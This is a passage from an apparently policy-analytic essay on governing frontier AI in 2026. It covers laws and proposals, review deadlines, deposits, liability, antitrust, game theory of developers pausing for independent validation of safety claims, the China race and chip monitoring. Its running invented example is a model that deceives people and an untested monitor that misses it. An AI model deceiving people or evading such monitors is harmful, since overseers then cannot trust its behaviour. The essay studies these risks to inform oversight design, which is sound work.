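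For now, federal oversight is mostly voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The article also reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up the pending AI bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

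Bills like these may get further once the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 (*Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report), but Trump can still veto them. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (*Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Common Dreams).

A federal law could also remove protection that already exists. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation proposed to copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026) examined this plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, and warns that overriding state law is quick, whereas developing ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement could take years. In the meantime, the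 state laws would no longer apply and parts of the federal system would not yet work. If Congress removed SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework and did not replace that duty, a validation condition in a framework would become voluntary again.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic had taken a slightly different position in June, when it accepted that Congress could override state law on these risks if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

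AI Futures Project is less worried about preparation and thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation". The two sides disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. An order to stop training needs little science, while a test for loss of control needs a lot. A validation condition lies in between, because an outside team could use existing methods to test the monitor's 95% figure but not to settle whether the whole safety case was right.

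### The White House accord

The voluntary alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

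An auditor under the accord could check whether a company had followed its own validation condition, and the board committee could grant waivers. But the accord could not make a company adopt the condition or keep it. Amodei welcomed the accord but, according to InfoCom, argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments.

The table compares the main laws and proposals.

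| Law or proposal | Trigger | Could it stop a scaling decision? | Where a validation condition could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force, with a voluntary code | Computing power used in training, or designation as a systemic risk | Yes, for release in the EU | The code's rules on independent evaluation |
| SB 53, in force | Computing power and revenue | It provides for fines, not a stop | The developer's published framework |
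| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Internal use of frontier models, and incidents | Its reporting duties would not | The confidential risk summary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release of a highly capable model | No | CAISI's evaluation |
| Amodei's outline | A new frontier model, or a capability threshold | Yes | The risk assessment or the agency's requirements |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Advanced AI development | Yes | The new agency's model reviews |
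| White House accord, signed | Signing it | No | The external auditor's tasks |

### If the checking is late

Any law with a deadline for checking needs a default rule for whether the developer may proceed if the check is unfinished by then. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and within a fixed time. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

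Khan calls this a mandate "whose failure mode is automatic permission", because the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks CAISI would have less trouble getting computing power than hiring scarce experts, who can earn far more in industry, or setting up secure computing for classified work.

As an invented example, suppose an agency has 60 days for each review and can check 20 essential claims in that time. One developer with 12 claims would get a full review. If three developers each submitted 12 claims in the same week, the agency would leave 16 of the 36 unchecked, and under OpenAI's rule all three could proceed. A developer could make an incomplete review more likely by submitting a long, complicated safety case when the agency was already busy.

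The opposite default, in which everybody waits until the agency has finished, would give developers a reason to submit short, clear safety cases. But it would let the agency block a model by doing nothing, without having to give a reason or defend its decision in court. A government that disliked the agency's work could also cut its budget and accidentally stop the whole industry.

Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. American merger review works somewhat like this. Companies usually have to wait 30 days and can then merge if the authorities have done nothing. The authorities can extend the wait by requesting more information, but they must go to court to block the merger. An AI agency could extend the wait once, for a fixed period, after which a named official would have to allow or refuse the decision and publish the reasons.

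A better default for a validation condition would apply to each claim separately. At the deadline, the agency would remove any AI-produced claim that nobody had validated, and the developer could proceed if the rest of its argument still met the standard. In the earlier safety case for B, removing the monitor test raises the estimated risk to 6.25%, above the 2% limit, so training would have to wait. But suppose the developer had used the time to strengthen its sandbox, and a validator had confirmed that only 5% of attempts get out. The risk without the monitor would then be

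0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, or 1.25%

and training could start. This rule allows for a slow agency without letting its slowness count as evidence of safety. The EU's code of practice has a weaker version. A developer that searches for qualified outside evaluators and cannot find any may continue, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Contracts, deposits and liability

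Developers could also bind themselves by contract, which would not require Congress to act. Several companies could promise each other to follow the same validation condition and let the others sue if one broke that promise. But if the invented developer approved B too early and nothing went wrong, its competitors might struggle to show how much the breach had cost them.

The contract could state a sum in advance, although American courts generally refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the likely loss. Each developer could also pay a deposit to a neutral organisation, which would keep the money if evaluators found a breach. To deter a purely financial calculation, the deposit multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain from cheating. Suppose starting early is worth $2 billion to a developer. If evaluators catch 70% of breaches, as in the earlier example, the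 deposit would have to be more than

$2 billion / 0.7 ≈ $2.9 billion

If evaluators catch only 20% of breaches, the deposit would have to be more than $10 billion. Better access for evaluators would therefore make the scheme much cheaper. The contract also has to let someone other than the developer decide whether a breach occurred. Courts might treat a very large deposit as an unenforceable penalty.

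Liability relies on the people a model harms, rather than on competitors, to hold the developer to account. Amodei, whom thezvi quotes, wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every AI regulation. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself. A validation condition could help define reasonable care. If B harmed people because the monitor missed its deception, the victims could point out that the developer had relied on A's test without asking anyone to check it. If other leading developers normally validated such claims, that would be further evidence of carelessness.

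In its blueprint, OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms. Khan considers this the least developed part of the plan, because it does not specify what standard of care applies, who can sue, or whether following the rules is a defence or merely evidence of care. A more basic problem is that a court can award damages only after the harm has occurred. The threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the disaster would be large enough to bankrupt the developer or kill the people who would have sued.

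An insurer would have a financial reason to look at the evidence before anything went wrong. It could charge less to insure a model whose essential claims had passed validation, or refuse to cover one whose claims had not. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for the disasters that matter most here. They would probably exclude those disasters or cap payouts, so insurance is more likely to encourage validation of claims about ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

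### Whether rivals may agree to wait

A contract between competitors could break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about competitors who agree to limit what they sell. A promise by the leading developers to release nothing for 90 days might look like such an agreement. A safety motive would not necessarily make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work.

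*10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats antitrust liability as a risk that developers can reduce, not as a bar to cooperation. An agreement to wait for validation should be easier to defend than an agreement to delay, because it sets a standard for evidence and does not fix a price, a quantity or a release date. Each developer could go ahead as soon as its own claims had passed. The antitrust risk would grow if developers used the agreement to exchange release plans, or if they controlled the validators and made them slow to serve a new competitor. To reduce that risk, an independent organisation could set the standard and deal with each developer separately.

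The scheme in which all developers pause when one model fails a test is harder to defend, because a developer would have to stop work on a model that had passed. Having an auditor tell the other developers about the failure, as Alaga and Schuett suggested, might reduce the problem, but the developers would still have agreed to stop together.

Developers can avoid most of the risk under competition law in two ways. Each can adopt a validation condition on its own, or they can jointly ask a legislature to require one, since American law generally allows competitors to make such requests together. If the law requires every developer to wait, they do not need an agreement among themselves. Competition law is therefore a reason to prefer legislation to a private pact, but it is no reason for a developer to delay a commitment it makes alone.

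### Who would control the checkers

Critics of these laws fear that the companies would come to control the regulator. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, expects this to happen with the kind of federal testing that Amodei supports. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He points out that regulators can take years to approve a new drug or aircraft, and expects China to win if AI models face similar waits.

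Amodei made a similar complaint about medicine in June, when he wrote that drug approval typically takes seven to eight years and called for reforms. His plan for AI could avoid some of that delay because there are far fewer developers, about five at the frontier by Khan's count. A validation condition would also cover only the essential claims, and the claim-by-claim default would let a developer proceed if it could make its case without the unchecked ones. Sacks is right that the queue could become long without these limits.

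Hot Air alleges that the outside auditors are legally separate from Anthropic but depend on the same funders and social circles. If so, a law requiring their approval would give Anthropic influence over its competitors. The column also quotes a criticism of the October draft bill, which defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's and about a hundredth of what today's leading models use, so the bill might affect companies far behind the frontier. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would protect small companies.

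Dave Karpf starts from a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) but draws a different conclusion. He argues that supervisors inside banks have influence only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He also doubts that evaluators will stay independent if AI companies offer them several times their current pay. His argument is a good reason to give validators legal authority, though Hot Air's is a reason to choose them carefully.

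Khan suggests that, because there are so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of licensing private companies, so developers would not be paying their own assessors. But the government would need to hire people who had worked at the leading developers, since few others have the necessary skills, and some would later go back. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before officials can return to the industry. Developers may contribute to the tests, but a public body should have the final say on their content and publish the methods. Otherwise, a neutral law could rely on tests that the companies had designed to suit themselves.

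The opposite danger is that a government uses the checks against companies it dislikes. An official who could block any model with "unacceptable" risk could demand favours in return for approval. In his June essay, Amodei treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a potential tyrant, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In that essay, Anthropic proposed limiting the power to block deployment to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse) and asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

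A validation condition gives officials less freedom than a general power to judge risk. They would have to name an essential claim that had not passed validation in order to stop B. The developer could respond by fixing the monitor, finding other evidence or challenging the validator's report in court. An official could still abuse the process by choosing a hostile validator or an impossible pass mark. The law could prevent some of this by assigning validators at random from a licensed list and making the agency publish pass marks before it sees the results. Khan points out that every change to binding rules normally requires public consultation and stated reasons. This makes the rules slower to update, but also harder for a company or a president to rewrite in private.

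## Whether a commitment survives a rival that breaks it

Whatever form a developer's commitment takes, some competitor may still be free to proceed because it never signed, can hide a breach or works in another country. A developer that waits for validation may then lose customers, staff and influence to one that does not. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem. They differ in whether a developer would still want to proceed if it knew its rival was waiting.

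The invented developer, Elm, has one competitor, Oak. Every month, each developer either waits for validation of its essential claims or proceeds without it. The table gives one developer's score for each of the four possible results, on an invented scale where higher is better.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It proceeds and the rival waits (T) | 5 | 4 |
| Both wait (R) | 3 | 5 |
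| Both proceed (P) | 1 | 2 |
| It waits and the rival proceeds (S) | 0 | 0 |

### If each developer wants to proceed alone

In the prisoner's dilemma, Elm does better by proceeding whatever Oak does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Oak waits, and 1 instead of 0 if Oak proceeds. Oak reasons in the same way, so both proceed and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting.

They may escape this if they face the same choice every month and can react to each other. Suppose both wait until one discovers that the other has proceeded, and from then on both proceed for good. Discovery takes k months. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer gives to next month's result compared with this month's. If both keep waiting, Elm's total is

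3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If Elm secretly proceeds, it gets 5 a month until Oak finds out and 1 a month after that:

5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ)

Waiting is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ. In terms of the letters in the table, the condition is

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

| Months until discovery (k) | Smallest δ at which waiting holds |
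|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

An embedded evaluator might discover a breach within a month, while an annual review could take a year. Faster discovery lets less patient developers keep their promises. But even when developers value future payoffs highly (a high δ), waiting is possible but not guaranteed, because both will still proceed without validation if each expects the other to.

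The value of δ depends on a developer's patience and on how likely it is that next month's choices will still matter. They might not matter once one developer has a decisive lead. If Elm's new model improved its successors so fast that Oak could never catch up, Oak could no longer punish Elm by proceeding too. If a developer's patience gives next month a weight of 0.98, but it sees a 10% chance each month that somebody will gain such a lead, then δ is 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88. That is slightly too low to sustain waiting if discovery takes six months. With a 2% chance, δ would be 0.96, which is enough even if discovery takes a year. This calculation still understates the temptation to proceed, because it treats a decisive lead only as the end of the game and ignores that the developer that proceeds alone is the most likely to gain that lead.

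A known end date is worse for the commitment. If both developers knew which training run would be the last that mattered, neither would fear punishment after it, so neither would wait for validation before starting it. Both would foresee this, so neither would wait before the previous run either, and so on back to the present.

AI Futures Project compares its proposed cap on risk to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It thinks companies could slow down step by step if they all trusted the same risk assessments. But it calls the arrangement very fragile, because any frontier company could break it and send everyone back to racing.

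### If each developer would rather wait too

In the assurance game, proceeding alone gives Elm only 4, because it wins customers but runs the risk that B deceives people and an untested monitor misses it. Waiting together gives Elm 5, so its only reason to proceed is the fear that Oak will. If Elm thinks Oak will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 5p on average and proceeding is worth 4p + 2(1 − p). Waiting is at least as good when

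5p ≥ 2p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3

Elm will wait if it is confident enough that Oak will too, even without a threat of punishment. But if two developers distrust each other, both will proceed, and neither can gain by waiting alone.

Verification helps more here because it can supply that confidence. Suppose Elm starts with a 50% belief that Oak is keeping its promise. Evaluators inside Oak, who would catch 70% of false claims and never accuse an honest company, then report that they found nothing. Elm's confidence rises to

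0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

and Elm waits. If the evaluators would catch only 20% of false claims, its confidence would rise to just 0.56 and it would proceed. In a prisoner's dilemma, good news about Oak does not remove the temptation, since Elm gains most by cheating a rival that waits. Verification there works only by shortening the time to discovery, and even discovery within a month is too slow if δ is below 0.5.

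Confidence is harder to build among several developers. Suppose there are five at the frontier, and a developer that waits gets the same low payoff as before unless all the others wait too. If it gives each of the other four an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all four will is only 66% (0.9⁴), just short of the two-thirds needed. Developers need less confidence if they can put the waiting time to use. In the two-developer game, if Elm used it to fix security flaws, and so got 1 instead of 0 when Oak proceeded, a one-half probability that Oak would wait would be enough.

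Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the first model, the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits both games. Which one applies depends on what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals were waiting.

The assurance game probably fits companies whose leaders believe an unchecked model could be a disaster for themselves as well as others. The prisoner's dilemma fits leaders who think the risk is small, or who would accept almost any risk to be first. One company may employ both kinds of people, and its incentives can change. If the reward for proceeding alone rises from 4 to 6, perhaps because the company sees a chance to gain a decisive lead, an assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

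### Promises that lapse when a rival defects

Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies with exceptions that depend on what rivals do. A validation condition could likewise lapse if a competitor breaks its own promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, this clause lets each developer punish the other for defecting. If Elm promised to wait no matter what, Oak could proceed alone and collect 5 every month.

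The punishment also endangers everyone else. If each unvalidated model had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, Oak's breach would create a 5% risk, and Elm's response would raise the total to almost 10%.

A lapse clause can also destroy an agreement that nobody has broken:

1. Oak releases a stronger model three weeks after training it. It has kept its promise, and validation was quick because its safety case had only three essential claims.
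2. Elm cannot see the safety case. It concludes that Oak skipped validation, treats its own promise as lapsed and starts training B.
3. Oak learns that Elm has started without validation. This breach is real, so Oak's promise lapses too.
4. Elm sees Oak proceeding and takes this as proof that it was right in the first place.

Such mistakes can end an agreement even if they are rare. If each of two developers has a 2% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the chance that the agreement lasts two years is 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38%. With five developers, the chance is about 9%.

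One remedy is to let evaluators decide whether a breach has occurred, and to limit what follows. The draft validation clause already lets the board's safety committee waive the condition for one decision at a time, so an addition could use that power:

> 7. If an evaluator with access to a competitor reports that the competitor has broken its own validation condition, the committee may waive our condition for one decision, after giving the competitor 30 days to reply. Our condition then applies again.

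The 30 days delay Elm's response, but patient developers can tolerate that. With a discount factor δ of 0.96, developers keep their commitment to wait even if confirming a breach takes a year. An impatient developer might insist on a faster trigger and accept more false alarms.

### Limited punishments, conditional pledges and laws

The punishment also need not last for good. Suppose Elm and Oak go back to waiting after n months of proceeding, and that discovery takes one month. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating once gains a developer 2 (5 instead of 3) and then costs it 2 in each month of punishment (1 instead of 3). Waiting therefore holds when

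δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1

One month of punishment is never enough to deter a violation, since δ is below 1. Two months are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54, which is close to the 0.50 needed with permanent punishment. The punishment has to last longer when violations take longer to discover. If discovery takes six months and δ is 0.95, the punishment has to last nine months. Because the punishment is temporary, a false alarm would give both developers some bad months but would not end the agreement.

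Elm could use a graduated response that starts with steps milder than proceeding without validation. It could ask for an explanation, then ask the evaluators to publish their findings, then claim a deposit that Oak had paid in advance. None of these steps makes Elm's own models more dangerous, but they may be too weak if Oak thinks a decisive lead is close.

Another remedy is a pledge that takes effect only once enough developers have signed, so that none has to wait alone while the others decide. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, but requiring all of them to agree gives each one a veto. Suppose five developers are considering a pledge, Elm has signed, and each of the others has an independent 70% chance of signing. The pledge has a 24% chance of taking effect if all five must sign, and a 65% chance if any four are enough.

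International treaties have had the same problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because it needs ratification by 44 named states. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55% of emissions, and it took effect within a year of being adopted. With a lower threshold, though, an agreement may take effect without the country or company that matters most. An AI commitment could take effect once a set number of companies, together holding a minimum share of frontier computing power, have joined.

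Conditional pledges suit the assurance game, where developers want to wait once they know that others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would prefer to stay out of the pledge while the others joined, and those that joined would still be tempted to cheat.

A law that applies to every developer can change the payoffs. If proceeding without validation carried an expected penalty of more than 2 on the invented scale, Elm would do better to wait whatever Oak did. Waiting would give Elm 3 instead of less than 3 if Oak waited, and 0 instead of less than −1 if Oak proceeded. The law would also cover companies that refuse to sign anything. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei now thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance. A law would also spare developers the competition-law problems of a private pact.

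### What developers said and did in 2026

The best evidence about what people inside the companies want is the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Employees of several frontier developers published it in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that automation.

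More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party.

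In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI division, DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. thezvi notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies.

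John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters a lot in the assurance game, where Elm must believe that Oak is willing to wait and that Oak believes the same of Elm. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

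The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival companies share this worry, but weaker evidence that their companies would wait. Signing did not commit any company to anything, most employees did not sign, and a developer that planned to cheat would also benefit from a letter that encouraged others to slow down.

The companies' leaders went further on 12 September, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. In nine hours, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, confirms that Musk, who runs xAI, supported a slower pace. But four days later, Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that some technology leaders resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety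 on their own.

Developers kept releasing new models. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The company followed with two more models in November. Google launched its four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. According to Freedom Bunker, Google claims first place in a ranking of coding agents for the last of them, Neon, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

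The companies had endorsed a slower pace without agreeing on what anyone would stop doing, so none of this was defection. The releases are also poor evidence of how rivals respond to restraint, since a company may have trained a model months before releasing it. Outsiders would need to know when each company started its next training run and what safety evidence it had by then.

Anthropic later held back more than its rivals had agreed to. Besides postponing pretraining, it stopped the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). Freedom Bunker reports that the release pause is to last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

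In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" given how close the race is. The article compares it with OpenAI's recent delays, but those followed OpenAI's own accidents and poor test results, so it isn't clear that either company delayed because its rival did. Hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence, but the article mentions no promise by OpenAI to match the six weeks.

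A company in the prisoner's dilemma above would not choose to wait alone, so Anthropic's delay is some evidence that its situation is different. But the delay may have done the company little harm. Smaller-scale research continued, and The Straits Times reports that moving staff to security work helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic's share price also rose on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Companies may therefore keep to short waits that also benefit them, even without an agreement. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would wait several months while a rival catches up.

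### The argument about China

An American law could apply to Google or xAI but not to a developer in China. Critics of regulation conclude that American restraint would give China the lead. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" while the West does not.

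Although Anthropic supports pacing, it gives a more detailed version of this concern in a paper on AI leadership in 2028. It argues that countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for using it, so democracies have to stay ahead. Their main advantage is computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025) said in Senate testimony that computing power is the only major resource in which China meaningfully lags.

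Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic says they do this by using smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and by *distilling* American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. If American developers wait eight weeks for validators while Chinese ones keep working, the American lead could shrink by up to eight weeks with each new model.

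The Transformer article warns that technology companies use the race with China to lobby for policies they want anyway, including weaker regulation. That is a reason to check the companies' numbers, but it does not show that the race is unimportant.

AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they copy American work. The effect can be roughly estimated. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months. If the lead is six months and China would need a year to catch up with a halted America, Chinese developers with nothing new to copy would advance at about half their present speed. If American developers then stood still for the 126 days in Gould and Bostock's estimate, they would lose about 63 days of their lead. That is roughly a third of it, compared with the two-thirds they would lose if Chinese developers kept their present speed.

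The size of the effect is uncertain. In *America First*, mtslive finds it very plausible that coordination between American companies would also slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. An American wait would do less to slow Chinese progress if the United States prevented distillation and theft, because Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, though Chinese developers would presumably be further behind to begin with.

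AI Futures Project's second reply is that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to build a much stronger one, China might steal it soon afterwards. Waiting while improving security could leave America with a larger lead when it matters most. This argument supports waiting only if developers use the time for security as well as validation, as Anthropic says it is doing.

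The group also suggests that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This is a national version of the lapse clause and has the same weakness. A mistaken intelligence report about a secret Chinese project could end the American wait, which might give China a reason to start one. Governments would therefore need some way to check on each other.

### What monitoring chips could show

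Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China but acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but each would learn only what the other chose to report. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how states could learn more by monitoring AI chips and the data centres that house them.

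Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips could also prove their approximate location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Amodei supports a bill that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, which might give inspectors a better starting point.

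Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of that work in a place both countries trusted. They could also limit how much data flows in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips could be used to answer users' questions but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere.

Suppose two countries ban training runs of more than 20 million chip-hours until a joint panel approves them. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 90% of these, 3.6 million are unexplained, too few for a banned run. But after six months the unexplained hours add up to 21.6 million, which is enough. So inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours over time and across sites.

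Combining sites matters because developers may be able to spread one training run across many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 advanced chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could hide 20 such groups more easily than one site with 100,000 chips. The researchers therefore prefer to track chips from the factories, fewer than 20 of which make advanced chips. Inspectors would also have to lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. At the rate of improvement Scher and Thiergart cite, training that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Most of the monitoring methods were years from ready when they wrote, although inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology with more access.

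Long agreements create another temptation to break them. AI Futures Project warns that unused chips could pile up and allow very fast progress once an agreement collapsed. In the prisoner's dilemma, this raises T, the reward for breaking the agreement. If T rose from 5 to 9 and discovery took six months, waiting would require a δ of at least 0.95 instead of 0.89.

Even perfect records of chip use could not show which research a decision relied on. Running A's monitor on 200 transcripts would take so little computing power that it would go unnoticed among the unexplained hours. If inspectors found the test in the register, they would know it had run, but not whether Elm's leaders had read the result or would have approved B without it. Evidence of that would be in drafts, messages and people's memories.

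Scher and Thiergart see a related difficulty in confirming that a developer correctly ran the experiments it cites in a safety case. They suggest rerunning the experiments or keeping logs that nobody can alter. Either could expose an invented result, but not a badly designed test like A's.

Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal more. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective for many kinds of claim. But foreign inspectors would need something like an embedded evaluator's access to learn why a company approved a training run, and a government might regard that as spying. An engineer who reported her own country's violation to a rival state would take a much greater risk than one who called an American regulator.

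States could make approval depend only on a list of claims, so that they would not have to ask what research a developer relies on. Before a large training run, the developer would submit its safety case to the joint panel, which would count an essential claim produced by AI only after independent validation. Chip monitoring could help show that the run had not started before the panel finished. The leaders might privately trust unvalidated research, but they could not use it to get permission to train. Both governments would still have to let the panel see sensitive evidence and accept its verdict on their own companies' models.
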